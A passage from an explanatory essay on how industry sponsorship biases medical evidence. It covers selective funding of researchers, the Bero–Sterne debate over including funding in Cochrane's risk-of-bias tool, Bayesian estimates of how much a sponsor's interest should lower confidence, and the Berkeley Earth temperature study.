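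### Funding honest people who already agree

In most of these examples, somebody makes a choice within a study that helps the sponsor. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that a company can shift a whole field without any such choice, by funding honest scientists whose methods happen to suit it.

Their example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias. Because arrhythmias often precede heart attacks, many cardiologists in the 1980s expected that suppressing them would save lives. They disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which would take years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should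 evaluate such drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Counting irregular heartbeats gradually became the normal method, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989, results from a large randomised trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs greatly increased them. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

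Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth had recommended the same methods before working with industry. A sceptic could still say that the money influenced the researchers without their noticing. To show that the process doesn't depend on such influence, Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which funding cannot affect what any scientist believes about the evidence.

The simulation has 20 scientists, who choose between giving patients a drug and giving them nothing. Giving nothing is slightly better, with a success rate of 50% compared with 45% for the drug. In each round, each scientist picks the option they currently think is better and tries it on 50 to 100 patients. They share the results with colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

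The scientists' methods differ, however. One might count a steadier heartbeat as a success, while another counts only survival. The simulation represents this by giving each scientist their own success rates for the two options, which vary randomly around the true rates. With some scientists' methods, the drug will look better than no treatment no matter how many patients they treat.

Scientists also leave the field occasionally, and each newcomer adopts the methods of a scientist already there. Newcomers are more likely to learn from scientists who treat more patients, much as a busy laboratory trains more students.

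A company then starts funding any scientist whose methods overstate the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, which was three percentage points in the main simulations. The money only pays for extra patients. Suppose that all 20 scientists start with 75 patients a round, and that five qualify for funding, which gives each of them another 100. Their share of all patients rises from 25% to about 44%. They therefore supply much more of the data that everyone learns from, and train more of the next generation, who inherit their methods and may qualify for funding in turn.

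In the simulations, company money made the scientists less likely to settle on the better option, and larger grants had a larger effect. The company could influence the result only because the scientists used different methods, which let it choose which of them to fund.

When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive scientists, the results got worse. Company grants had made the company's preferred scientists more productive, so the agency funded them too. Results improved when the agency ignored industry-funded work in choosing whom to fund.

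Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in this model knows in advance whose methods will favour it, which no real company could. In their version, the company learns this by funding scientists and seeing what they find. They expected this to weaken the effect, but the company still disrupted the consensus, and when methods varied a lot it could even lead the scientists to the wrong answer. They found that adding a funder that chose scientists at random largely counteracted the company's influence. They also doubt that a public agency could reliably identify industry-funded work in order to ignore it, because disclosures are patchy.

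Simulations like these show that the process can work, but not how often it does, and the heart drugs are only one case. If the process is common, asking whether a study's authors are honest will often miss the problem. A cardiologist in 1985 could have trusted every author and still been badly misled, because very few researchers were funded to measure deaths.

### What a reader can detect

The table shows where each kind of influence is likely to be visible. "Full set of studies" includes unpublished trials, such as those in the FDA's files.

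| Route | The single paper | A registry entry or protocol | The full set of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | No, since the paper covers only the question asked | No | Yes, as a gap where unwelcome questions should be |
| Weak comparator or unfair dose | Often, if the reader knows the usual treatment | Yes, including rules on changing doses | Not needed, but shows how common it is |
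| Outcome switched afterwards | Rarely | Yes, if written before the results | Not needed |
| Analysis switched afterwards | Rarely | Yes, if it sets out the analysis in detail | Not needed |
| Unfavourable trial left unpublished | No | Yes, if the company registered the trial | Yes |
| Slanted conclusions | Yes, by comparing them with the results | Sometimes | Not needed |
| Hidden authorship | No | No | No; it takes internal documents or a witness |
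| Selection of researchers | No | No | Only if some studies used other methods |

Registries fill several of the gaps that a paper leaves, and Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect among registered trials than among unregistered ones. But a registry entry can show that a trial took place without giving its results. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in the data Oostrom used, even though the teams who compiled those data had searched company and regulators' files as well as journals.

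## Whether sound methods make the funder irrelevant

A sponsor can influence the evidence in ways that nobody could find by reading the published paper. Many researchers still think it wrong to give a study less weight because of who paid for it. They would judge the methods and nothing else, and their case rests on four premises:

1. Whether a result is true does not depend on who paid for the study.
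2. A sponsor can make a result wrong only by changing some feature of the study.
3. Reviewers can see those features, so they can judge them directly.
4. Marking a study down for its funder is unfair to honest researchers and discourages good work.

If all four hold, there is no reason to discount a study because of who funded it. Someone comparing the two migraine trials would look for faults in each and, finding none, give them equal weight.

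### Truth and origin

Premise 1 is correct, because a payment to the researchers cannot change whether the migraine drug prevents headaches.

People commit the genetic fallacy when they accept or reject a claim purely because of where it came from ("genetic" refers to origins, not genes). A common example involves the chemist August Kekulé, who said he had thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure, so rejecting the ring because of the dream would be a mistake. Someone who argues that the drug doesn't work because its maker paid for the trial makes the same mistake, as does someone who accepts the public agency's result simply because the agency is public.

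But chemists didn't have to trust Kekulé's dream, because they could test the structure themselves. Readers of a drug trial can't re-examine the 400 patients, so they take the researchers' word for how many dropped out, who counted the headaches and whether there were other trials. When a claim rests on somebody's word, it is reasonable to ask how reliable such sources usually are. A house buyer who learns that the seller chose the surveyor has a reason to rely less on a clean survey, though the roof may still be sound.

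The fallacy is therefore to treat a claim's origin as proof that it is false. Readers can legitimately use the origin as evidence of how reliable the claim is, and it matters more when they have to take more on trust. The funder of a mathematical proof hardly matters, because any competent mathematician can check each step. When a company releases a trial's protocol, data and analysis code, readers can check more of the report themselves, so the funder matters a little less.

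### Influence that leaves each study intact

Premise 2 is nearly true of a single trial, because funding can't change the result unless someone does something differently, such as choosing a weaker comparison drug or switching the main outcome.

The argument that sound methods make the funder irrelevant fails for a set of studies. A company can mislead readers by withholding sound trials that had unfavorable results or, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation, without interfering with any study.

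A defender of the argument could answer by using "methods" in the wide sense, which includes even the sponsor's choice of whom to fund. Premise 2 then becomes true almost by definition, but premise 3 becomes much less plausible, because reviewers would have to see unpublished trials and the company's grant decisions as well as the methods section. The argument seems convincing partly because "methods" can have the wide meaning in one premise and the narrow meaning in the next.

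### What reviewers can see

Reviewers often can't assess even the methods in the narrow sense. Jørgensen, Paludan-Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias*, examined how reviewers had used Cochrane's original risk-of-bias tool in 2014. Of 1,242 trials, 89% had at least one "unclear" rating, and only about 6% had a low risk of bias in every standard domain. With so few low-risk trials, reviewers could seldom check whether these trials' results differed from the rest. About 70% of the Cochrane reviews had planned such an analysis, and 19% carried one out.

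Two reviewers who rate the same trial may also disagree. The published comments that Jørgensen and colleagues collected often mention modest agreement between raters, and *Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials* advises that ratings are likely to be reproducible only if reviewers have detailed criteria. Cochrane has since revised its tool, but improving the questions doesn't provide facts the researchers left out of their report.

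Knowing who funded a study can help readers judge it when checks of its methods are imperfect. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 company trials have a serious fault, compared with five of every 100 independent trials, and that reviewers catch half of the faults in each group. Of the 90 company trials that pass the check, ten (11%) are faulty, compared with about 2.6% of the independent trials that pass. Passing lowers the chance of a fault in both groups, but a company trial that has passed is still about four times as likely to be faulty as an independent one. If reviewers caught 95% of the faults, only about 1.2% of the company trials that passed and 0.3% of the independent ones would be faulty, and few readers would need to worry about who had paid.

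The example assumes that company trials start with more faults than other trials. If both groups started with the same rate, knowing the funder would add nothing, however poor the checks were. Nobody has measured the rate of hidden faults directly. Cochrane found a funding effect that the usual ratings did not explain, which is indirect evidence that the rates differ, though some of the effect may come from companies backing better drugs.

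Premise 3 is closer to true when reviewers can see more of a trial's documents. A team led by Tom Jefferson reviewed trials of the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) using the company's full study reports instead of journal articles. The team found that reviewers who had the original protocol could often judge directly whether reporting was biased instead of guessing at the risk. But the standard tool for assessing bias left out some of the facts that mattered most to the team. Jørgensen and colleagues quote the team's complaint that the tool omits the dates when researchers wrote the protocol, enrolled patients and learned who had received which treatment. Without those dates, reviewers can't tell whether the protocol came before the results.

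### Fairness and the charge of McCarthyism

Premise 4 combines a moral complaint with a prediction about incentives. In the best-known version of the complaint, *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (1993) objected to journals' disclosure rules because he thought they encouraged readers to judge the author instead of the work. His title refers to Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against supposed communists in 1950s America, in which people lost jobs and reputations because of their associations.

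A 2008 opinion piece in The Washington Times adapted the McCarthy-era question "Are you now, or have you ever been" to ask whether a scientist had taken money from companies. The piece complained that a scientist who answered yes was distrusted despite an excellent record and would probably be barred from government advisory boards.

One reply is that a disclosure rule doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing, just as a judge who steps aside from a relative's case doesn't admit to any. Dennis Thompson explained in an article published the same year as Rothman's that the rules do not assume that most doctors or researchers let money influence them. *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* cites Thompson's article in its response to Lisa Rosenbaum, a later critic of the rules.

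The comparison also fails because a sponsor's stake in a result affects how far readers can rely on the sponsor's report of it, whereas an actor's politics had no bearing on whether the actor could act. Giving a trial less weight is a judgment about evidence and need not involve judging the researchers' honesty. Patients also have a claim to fairness, and they are harmed if doctors give a weak result too much weight.

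Rothman's worry applies more strongly to readers who judge a study by its disclosure alone. Someone who dismisses the drug maker's migraine trial without reading it is doing what he feared. Barring scientists from a committee penalizes them, so it needs a better justification than privately doubting a study does.

The prediction about incentives is partly right. If readers discount every company trial equally, a company can't reduce the discount by giving up control of the data. But it also has nothing to gain from giving up control if readers ignore funding. If readers instead discount a trial less when outsiders hold the data and decide whether to publish, companies have a reason to give outsiders that control.

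The blog post *Conflicts of Interest in Science* describes a broader complaint by Thomas Stossel and David Shaywitz. They argued that companies' relationships with leading researchers had helped to produce new hormones, cancer drugs and devices for damaged hearts, and that criticism of those relationships had gone too far and might hold back medicine. This is a good argument against banning the relationships. It doesn't show that a company's trial of its own cancer drug deserves the same weight as an independent one, because a drug can be valuable even if its maker has exaggerated the benefit.

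### The Bero–Sterne exchange

Cochrane researchers have argued over whether funding belongs in a risk-of-bias assessment. In the 2008 edition of the Cochrane Handbook, its manual for reviewers, Cochrane let them count sponsorship under an optional heading, but in the 2011 edition it told them not to.

Many reviewers didn't tell readers who had funded the trials. *Reporting of conflicts of interest from drug trials in Cochrane reviews* (Roseman, Turner and colleagues, 2012) examined 151 drug reviews published in 2010. Only 46 (30%) gave the funding source of any trial, and only 30 (20%) did so for every trial. Sixteen gave any information about trial authors' financial ties to industry or employment by it. In at least 11 reviews, the reviewers appear to have recorded the funding sources but left them out. The 46 reviews that did report funding put the information in 22 different combinations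 of places.

Lisa Bero and her colleagues on that study urged Cochrane to reconsider its rule. In a 2013 editorial, she argued that funding source should be a standard item in the risk-of-bias tool. Jonathan Sterne, a statistician who had helped develop the tool, argued that it should not be.

Jørgensen and colleagues list Bero's five reasons. She held that funding source fits the definition of bias, that evidence links it to bias, and that the tool's existing items do not capture this bias. She added that risks of bias can overlap, so funding needn't be separate from every other item, and that funding may cause bias even when companies have paid for every study in a review. The last point matters because such a review has no independent trials for comparison.

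Her best argument is that her opponents could safely leave funding out only if reviewers could identify every mechanism of bias, measure it perfectly and build it into the meta-analysis. Reviewers plainly can't do that. Her claim that funding fits the definition of bias is weaker, because a funding source is not itself an error in a result. It may cause errors or help to predict them, but an honest trial run by a company may contain none.

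Counting funding might also penalise a study twice for the same fault, once for the company's money and again for whatever the company did with it. Roseman and colleagues considered this a minor problem because reviewers do not combine the ratings into a single score.

Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, agreed that conflicts of interest were a huge problem and that Cochrane was handling them badly, but he thought the tool was the wrong place to deal with them. He pointed out that industry trials tend to have skilled, experienced staff who follow detailed written procedures. He saw little evidence that their methods were more often flawed or that fraud was more common. He thought the main problems were unreported outcomes, unpublished trials and the choice of comparator.

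One of his examples was VIGOR, Merck's trial comparing its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older one, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer serious stomach problems but five times as many heart attacks (confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). The VIGOR paper suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. Of its 13 principal authors, 11 had financial ties to Merck and the other two worked there. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after another trial also found a raised risk. By then, an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

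Sterne argued that the published figures had already shown the danger. If reviewers had rated VIGOR at high risk of bias because Merck funded it, they would have given readers a reason to doubt its most important finding, the heart-attack figures, which Merck had no motive to invent. Merck's interest did give readers good reason to doubt the paper's explanation for the heart attacks.

A later meta-analysis, which Sterne cites, shows how much the choice of comparator can matter. It found that rofecoxib's class of drugs moderately raised the risk of heart attacks and similar events. High doses of the older painkillers ibuprofen and diclofenac also raised it, but high doses of naproxen did not. If Merck had compared rofecoxib with high-dose diclofenac, the trial might have shown little difference in heart attacks, even with equally good randomisation and blinding.

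Sterne's best argument is that a warning on each trial would often be in the wrong place. He thought it made little sense to rate the published Tamiflu trials as biased when the problem was almost certainly that negative trials were missing. Their absence biased the meta-analysis, and marking down the published trials would not recover the missing ones. He wanted every Cochrane review to display and discuss conflicts of interest, and thought a company's involvement might justify searching especially hard for unreported results and looking closely at the comparator. He also wanted reviewers to compare all available treatments together, so that a sponsor's choice of comparator would matter less.

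A trial's worst domain normally sets its overall risk-of-bias rating, so counting company funding as a high-risk domain would put every company-funded trial at high risk overall. A reviewer who analysed only low-risk trials would then have to leave out every company-funded trial, which for many drugs would remove most of the evidence.

Bero and Sterne both thought the funder relevant, but they differed over whether reviewers should record it in the tool or elsewhere. They would probably also differ over what to conclude when reviewers search hard for missing trials and find none. On Sterne's approach, the funder is mainly a reason to search, so it adds little once the search is done. On Bero's, some doubt remains because the search may have missed some trials. Her view seems right where companies can still hide trials, but the doubt should shrink as registration and access to data improve.

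### What reviewers do now

Cochrane has kept funding out of its ratings but asks reviewers to consider it elsewhere. Its revised risk-of-bias tool, RoB 2, has no item on funding, as Sterne wanted. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* shows that the revised tool also drops the "other bias" heading, where reviewers used to put funding and many other concerns. *The judgement of biases included in the category "other bias"*, a survey of 768 Cochrane reviews, sorted the explanations under that heading into 31 categories and found that reviewers rated them inconsistently.

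Despite the rule against counting funding, 28 of 100 Cochrane reviews included funding or conflicts of interest in their risk-of-bias assessments (Lundh 2018). *Performing the review (C24-C75)*, Cochrane's standards for conducting a review, lists RoB 2 as the preferred tool for new reviews but allows the original for now, so some reviews can continue to count funding while others don't.

The same standards cover conflicts of interest in a separate item, which is "highly desirable" but not mandatory. Reviewers should consider whether a trial raises "notable concern about conflicts of interest" and how the conflict might have affected the trial's design, its result and the combined result of the review. Sterne located the Tamiflu problem in the combined result. The standards refer reviewers to a Handbook chapter by Boutron, Page and colleagues, *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among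 the included studies*, which covers how funding and authors' conflicts can affect the way researchers design, conduct and report a study.

A group led by Andreas Lundh and Asbjørn Hróbjartsson has been developing a tool called TACIT to help reviewers decide what counts as a notable concern. Lundh dates the decision to build it to autumn 2015, during the work on RoB 2. *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Reviewers answer questions about the trial's funders and its main academic researchers, then decide whether there is notable concern about either and about the trial as a whole. They also record whether they had enough information to decide. For the drug maker's migraine trial, reviewers would have to record that they don't know who held the data.

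Reviewers can use notable concerns to divide the trials into two groups, then compare the groups' results or see what happens when they leave out the trials that raise concern. A notable concern does not change a trial's risk-of-bias rating, so this gives Bero a formal place for funding without labelling a trial as faulty merely because a company paid for it. Grouping trials this way can't do much when every trial raises the same concern, the situation her fifth reason describes.

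Reviewers can already use an unfinished, unpublished version of Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, which comes with an Excel application. The developers invite feedback and planned to submit a paper in early 2026. In February 2026 they held a webinar, *How to address conflicts of interests in systematic reviews using TACIT*, to teach reviewers how to use the tool.

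Without an agreed method, reviewers have made up their own. *Cell therapy as a treatment of secondary lymphedema* gave studies a point for having no industry money or declared conflict, the same as for mentioning blinding. That penalises a motive regardless of what the company did. *Gut Microbiome-Targeted Nutrition Interventions and Growth among Children* instead gave worse ratings to studies whose funders owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. The second approach fits the evidence better, since Nejstgaard and colleagues found exaggerated effects where the funder could influence the trial, but no clear difference for commercial funding as such.

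Reporting has improved since the 2012 study, though not everywhere. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials* found that 13 of 29 meta-analyses in leading journals in 2017 and 2018 reported the funding of the trials they included, up from two of 29 in an earlier sample. All three Cochrane reviews among the 29 did so. But *User experience of applying AMSTAR 2 to appraise systematic reviews*, a commentary on a checklist for judging reviews, says that the vast majority of reviews still omit it.

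Even reviewers who report funding seldom use it in their analysis. Of 96 meta-analyses in *The Impact of Drug Trials With Financial Conflict of Interests*, 52 reported who had funded each trial, but only one compared trials according to their conflicts of interest. Six others had planned further analysis but did not have enough data. Readers of most reviews therefore have to work out for themselves whether the conclusion depends on the company-funded trials.

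### Careers, beliefs and campaigns

Defenders of company research often reply that everyone has interests. An academic may have built a career on a theory, a surgeon may believe in surgery, and a charity may fund research to support its campaign. They argue that if interests are a reason to discount research, readers would have to discount everyone's, so they might as well go back to judging the methods.

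Bero and Quinn Grundy answered in a 2016 article, *Why having a (nonfinancial) interest is not a conflict of interest*, that treating every interest as a conflict makes the real conflicts harder to manage. A researcher can refuse a company's money but can't give up beliefs, training and experience, and a committee that excluded everyone with a view would lose much of its expertise. There was also far more evidence that commercial funding biases research than that nonfinancial interests do.

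Critics think they drew the line in the wrong place. Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth argued in 2018 that there is no meaningful conceptual distinction between financial and non-financial conflicts, and few practical differences. The National Academies' definition supports them, since it isn't limited to money. So does a 2012 study by Norris and others, which Boutron and colleagues cite. It found that authors' medical specialties, as well as their conflicts of interest, contributed to disagreements between guidelines on breast-cancer screening.

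Cochrane's rules for its own reviewers reflect both views. Cochrane (2020) lists direct financial interests separately from other relevant interests. The examples in Cochrane (2023) include funding by not-for-profit organisations and reviewers who had worked on one of the studies under review. A reviewer who worked on a study has a reason to rate it favourably even if nobody paid them to run it.

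The critics seem right that a non-financial interest can be a conflict, but that doesn't mean every interest should reduce our trust in a study equally. A company's interest favours the same result in every trial of its drug, so averaging those trials won't remove any bias it causes. The company may also hold the data and be able to block publication of a trial. Academics often hold different beliefs, so their biases may partly cancel out across a field, and few can suppress a colleague's study. Their biases don't cancel out when a whole field shares a belief, as many cardiologists did about irregular heartbeats in the 1980s. A campaign group that pays for a study, wants a particular answer and controls publication is in much the same position as a company.

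The fact that everyone has interests is therefore a reason to look at more of them, including those behind the public agency's migraine trial. If the trial's lead researcher had argued for ten years that drugs of this type don't work, that wouldn't show that the trial was wrong, but it would be a good reason to check how carefully the researchers made sure that patients took their pills.

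## How far a sponsor's interest should lower confidence in a result

Bero and Sterne agreed that a sponsor's interest is relevant, but neither put a number on how much it should lower confidence in a result. Probability theory can provide that number, at least for simple cases. It also gives the exact condition under which a reader can ignore the funder.

### When the funder adds nothing

The vertical bar in the equation below means "given", so each side is the probability of a published result given certain facts. The funder adds nothing to the strength of the evidence if

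P(result | claim, methods, funder) = P(result | claim, methods)

both when the claim is true and when it is false. In words, once a reader knows everything relevant about the methods, the result is equally probable whoever paid. The funder then can't change the likelihood ratio, because it changes neither of the two probabilities that make it up.

"Methods" here has to cover everything the maker did, including any other trials it ran, and not only what the methods section reports. Someone who had watched every step of the maker's migraine trial, and knew of every other trial the maker had run, could ignore the maker's financial interest. A reader who has only the methods section can't, because the maker may have run other trials without publishing them.

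Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* models a scientific instrument that may or may not be reliable. The instrument's reading depends only on the fact it measures and on whether it is reliable. Once someone knows both, nothing else helps to predict the reading, not even whether the theory under test is true. A sponsor fits into this model as something that affects reliability. Someone who has checked a thermometer in ice water doesn't need to know who made it, and a reader who could observe a study's reliability directly wouldn't need to know who sponsored it.

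The equation is only about the strength of the result, but the funder might also change what a reader believes before seeing it. Companies try to back drugs that work, so a reader might reasonably be a little more hopeful about a drug that a company has paid to test.

### Five trials and one paper

Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the drug works (its power) and a 5% chance if the drug is useless (its false-positive rate). A favourable result is then 16 times as probable if the drug works (80/5). Suppose the reader initially thinks the drug has a 30% chance of working, which is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by 16 gives 48 to 7, or an 87% chance that the drug works.

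Now suppose the sponsor runs five such trials and publishes one favourable result if it gets any. A drug that works will almost always produce at least one (1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%), but a useless drug will do so 22.6% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The likelihood ratio falls to about 4.4, and the reader's belief that the drug works rises only to 65%, even if all five trials were flawless. The ratio would be 9.8 with two trials and 2.5 with ten.

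This calculation assumes that every trial has the same power and false-positive rate, that the results are independent given whether the drug works, and that the sponsor does nothing else to favor its drug. It also assumes that the reader knows there were five trials. The same arithmetic applies to a single trial that measures five unrelated outcomes, if the sponsor reports whichever one succeeded.

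The 4.4 is an average over very different records. If only one of the five trials succeeded, the full record would be strong evidence against the drug, by about 32 to 1, because a drug that works should succeed in about four. If four succeeded, it would favour the drug by almost 14,000 to 1. A reader who sees only the one paper can't tell which record it came from.

### When the reader doesn't know how many trials there were

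Readers seldom know how many trials a sponsor ran. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the sponsor ran one trial or ran five and picked a success. The ratio is then 6.5, much closer to 4.4 than to 16. A sponsor that picks from five is more likely to have a favourable result to publish, so seeing one should make the reader more suspicious of picking, here raising its probability from 50% to about 62%.

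| Chance that the sponsor picked from five trials instead of running one | Likelihood ratio of a favourable result | Belief that the drug works, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 87% |
| 5% | 13.8 | 86% |
| 20% | 9.9 | 81% |
| 50% | 6.5 | 74% |
| 100% | 4.4 | 65% |

Cochrane found that industry studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as others, which roughly shows where a typical company trial belongs in this table. Suppose that 30% of tested drugs work, that independent funders run one trial each and always publish it, and that the whole of Cochrane's gap comes from companies picking from five. Then about 40% of companies would have to do this, the ratio would be about 7.3, and a favourable company trial would raise belief to 76% instead of 87%. The discount should be smaller if companies do test better drugs.

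A sponsor that picks from five trials still needs one real success. Bovens and Hartmann consider a worse case, a source that may be unreliable and, if it is, gives favourable reports at a fixed rate regardless of the facts. They show that a second favourable report from such a source can make a theory less credible than it was after the first.

For example, suppose a source has an even chance of being reliable, and gives favourable reports 90% of the time if it isn't. It reports that two predictions of a theory came true, each of which had a 30% chance if the theory is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. Belief in the theory starts at 50%, rises to 56% after the first report and drops to 53% after the second. A reliable source would probably have reported that at least one of these unlikely predictions had failed, so trust in the source falls from 50% to 16% and then to 5%. After the second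 report, this loss of trust lowers belief in the theory more than the extra confirmation raises it. A reader might similarly distrust a company that reports that its pill helps with every complaint it tests, however unlikely the benefit.

Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, apply this approach to sponsorship. Their biased source still responds partly to the truth, which is more realistic for a drug company. They find that whether a second favourable study is worth more from the same source or a new one depends only on whether biased studies have a higher or lower likelihood ratio than unbiased ones. In the drug example the biased ratio is lower (4.4 against 16), so the second study is worth more from a new source. If the reader thinks each source has a 50% chance of being the kind that picks each result it reports from five, two favourable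 results have a combined ratio of about 31 if they come from one sponsor and about 42 if they come from two.

### When the sponsor reports a failure

A sponsor that runs five trials and publishes a success whenever it has one will report failure only when all five fail. All five fail 77% of the time if the drug is useless, and about three times in 10,000 if it works. A published failure from this sponsor therefore favours the conclusion that the drug is useless by about 2,400 to 1, compared with 4.75 to 1 (95/20) for a failure from someone who ran only one trial. For a reader who starts out 30% confident that the drug works, the single failed trial lowers that confidence to about 8%, and the sponsor's published failure lowers it to about one in 5,600.

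The 2,400 shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends heavily on the assumption that the trials are independent. If there is even a 2% chance that all five share a flaw that would make any drug fail, such as too low a dose, the ratio drops to about 38 to 1. That is still far stronger evidence than the single failure.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows the same lopsidedness in a small model. A researcher treats one patient in Milan and one in Copenhagen, then reports one patient's score. Patients score one point if they would have been healthy anyway and another if the treatment works in their city, each with an independent 50% chance. A reader who wants to know the average effect across the two cities starts with an estimate of 0.5. If the researcher chose the city at random, a score of 2 raises the estimate to 0.75 and a score of 0 lowers it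 to 0.25. If the researcher reported the better of the two patients, a score of 2 raises the estimate only to 0.71, but a score of 0 lowers it to zero, since the other patient must have scored 0 too.

In both examples, an unfavourable result gains strength because the sponsor would have published it only after several failures left it with nothing better. Other kinds of influence don't have this effect. Suppose a sponsor runs one trial and, if it fails, has a 50% chance of turning the failure into a success by reanalysing the data, whether or not the drug works. A favourable result from this sponsor has a ratio of only 1.7. An unfavourable one counts 4.75 to 1 against the drug, as it would from anyone else. A result against the sponsor's interest is therefore usually much stronger evidence than the same sponsor's favourable results. But it is stronger than a disinterested party's result only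 if the sponsor would have found it harder to avoid if the drug was useless than if it worked.

Readers also need to consider each claim in a paper separately, as Merck's rofecoxib trial showed. A sponsor can also benefit from a result that seems to go against its interest. For example, a company that reports disappointing results for an old drug may be about to launch a replacement.

### Berkeley Earth

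Richard and Elizabeth Muller founded Berkeley Earth in 2010 to re-examine the world's temperature records. Richard Muller, a physicist, had long criticized the scientific consensus on climate change. The project's biggest private backer was the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, which gave $150,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Berkeley scientists' climate data review puts them at center of national debate* (2011). Charles and David Koch were oil billionaires and the most prominent funders in the United States of efforts to prevent limits on burning fossil fuels.

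Several climate scientists distrusted the project before it published a paper. Kevin Trenberth of the National Center for Atmospheric Research suspected its team of having an agenda, and many people thought the Koch money confirmed this. Benjamin Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked why a scientist would accept funding from an organisation with no interest in advancing the science.

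Muller's team set out to analyse records from 39,000 weather stations, which he said was five times as many as other groups had used. Berkeley Earth says it tested five of the sceptics' concerns, including that growing cities had warmed the thermometers and that scientists had chosen or adjusted the data badly. None of them significantly affected the long-term warming trend. Muller (2012), in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, also attributed essentially all of the warming to human emissions, a stronger claim than the United Nations climate panel had made in its 2007 report.

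The Kochs' interest can't explain this result, since they presumably would have preferred the opposite one. But the reasoning behind the 2,400-to-1 figure doesn't apply here, because it assumes the sponsor could have buried the result. Muller said in 2011 that the donors would have no influence, and a federal laboratory had given $188,587, more than the Charles Koch Foundation had. The foundation's *Foundation Statement on Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature Project* (2017) also says that grant recipients have full control over their findings. If that is accurate, the money made no result more likely than another. Confidence in the finding should then depend on its methods, and the sponsor's interest should neither lower nor raise it.

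The same reasoning applies to the result the critics feared. Anyone who would have dismissed a finding of no warming because of the Koch money must have thought the money could bias the study toward that finding. If so, the study found warming despite the bias, and its finding should count at least as much as it would have without the Koch money. Anyone who thinks the foundation had no influence would have had to judge a finding of no warming by its methods too.

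Muller's own views probably matter more than the foundation's, because he made the judgment calls. He had said that the sceptics were raising legitimate concerns, so any leaning he had probably worked against the result he got. But the result wasn't a complete reversal for him, since he had warned people before the analysis was finished not to expect "any huge surprises". Three other groups had already found that the planet's surface had warmed by about 0.75°C since the start of the twentieth century, so a fourth result in agreement could add only limited support.

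Muller's claim about what caused the warming was less secure than the finding that warming had occurred. Grist reported that the work had not yet been peer reviewed. A former collaborator who had reviewed the paper was highly critical of it and thought it added nothing to scientists' understanding of the cause. When a result goes against the sponsor's interest, the sponsor's influence is a less likely source of error, but the researchers may still have made an ordinary mistake.

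### Deducting the same fault twice

Suppose a registry shows that a drug's maker ran five trials and published only one, which was favourable. With no results for the other four, a reader should cut the likelihood ratio from 16 to 4.4. If the reader distrusts company trials because companies might hide some, cutting the ratio again because the company paid would be a mistake, since the first cut already accounts for the hidden trials. Repeating the same proportional cut would lower the ratio to 1.2 and belief in the drug to 34%, barely above the 30% the reader started with.

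In the equation, a fault the reader has found counts as part of the methods. Who funded the study is then evidence only about what the reader still doesn't know.

A reader who deducts the average funding effect can easily count a fault twice, because the average already includes the effects of such faults. Missing studies probably account for much of the sponsorship effect that Oostrom found in psychiatric trials, so a reader who has confirmed that no trials are missing should deduct only the rest of that effect. Reviewers who use TACIT could make the same mistake if they marked a trial down once for a switched outcome and again for the funder's power to switch it.

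Finding one fault can still be a good reason to suspect others. A company that switched the main outcome of its trial may also have done something that nobody can check. Allowing for this isn't double counting, because it is a new conclusion about hidden faults. The same switch in a publicly funded trial should also raise suspicion, though perhaps less, because the researchers may have had less to gain.

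### What registration and open data change

A reader who knows how many results a sponsor chose from can sometimes correct for the selection completely. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares how much one random observation and the best of several help a decision-maker. If the random errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of several is more informative, provided that the decision-maker knows how many there were and sets a stricter standard.

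Suppose the sponsor in the drug example shows the reader the best of its five trials, and the reader accepts the result only if its one-sided p-value is below about 0.0102 instead of the usual 0.05. A useless drug then has a 5% chance of passing, the same as in a single ordinary trial. A drug that works has a 98% chance, compared with 80% in the single trial. The likelihood ratio is therefore 19.7, higher than the single trial's 16.

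This happens because the best of several normal errors varies less than a single error does, so less noise remains once the reader corrects for the upward bias. But if the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which very large values are more common, picking the best weakens the evidence however the reader adjusts. The comparison here is with one random trial. Seeing all five trials would be at least as informative as seeing only the best, and usually much more so.

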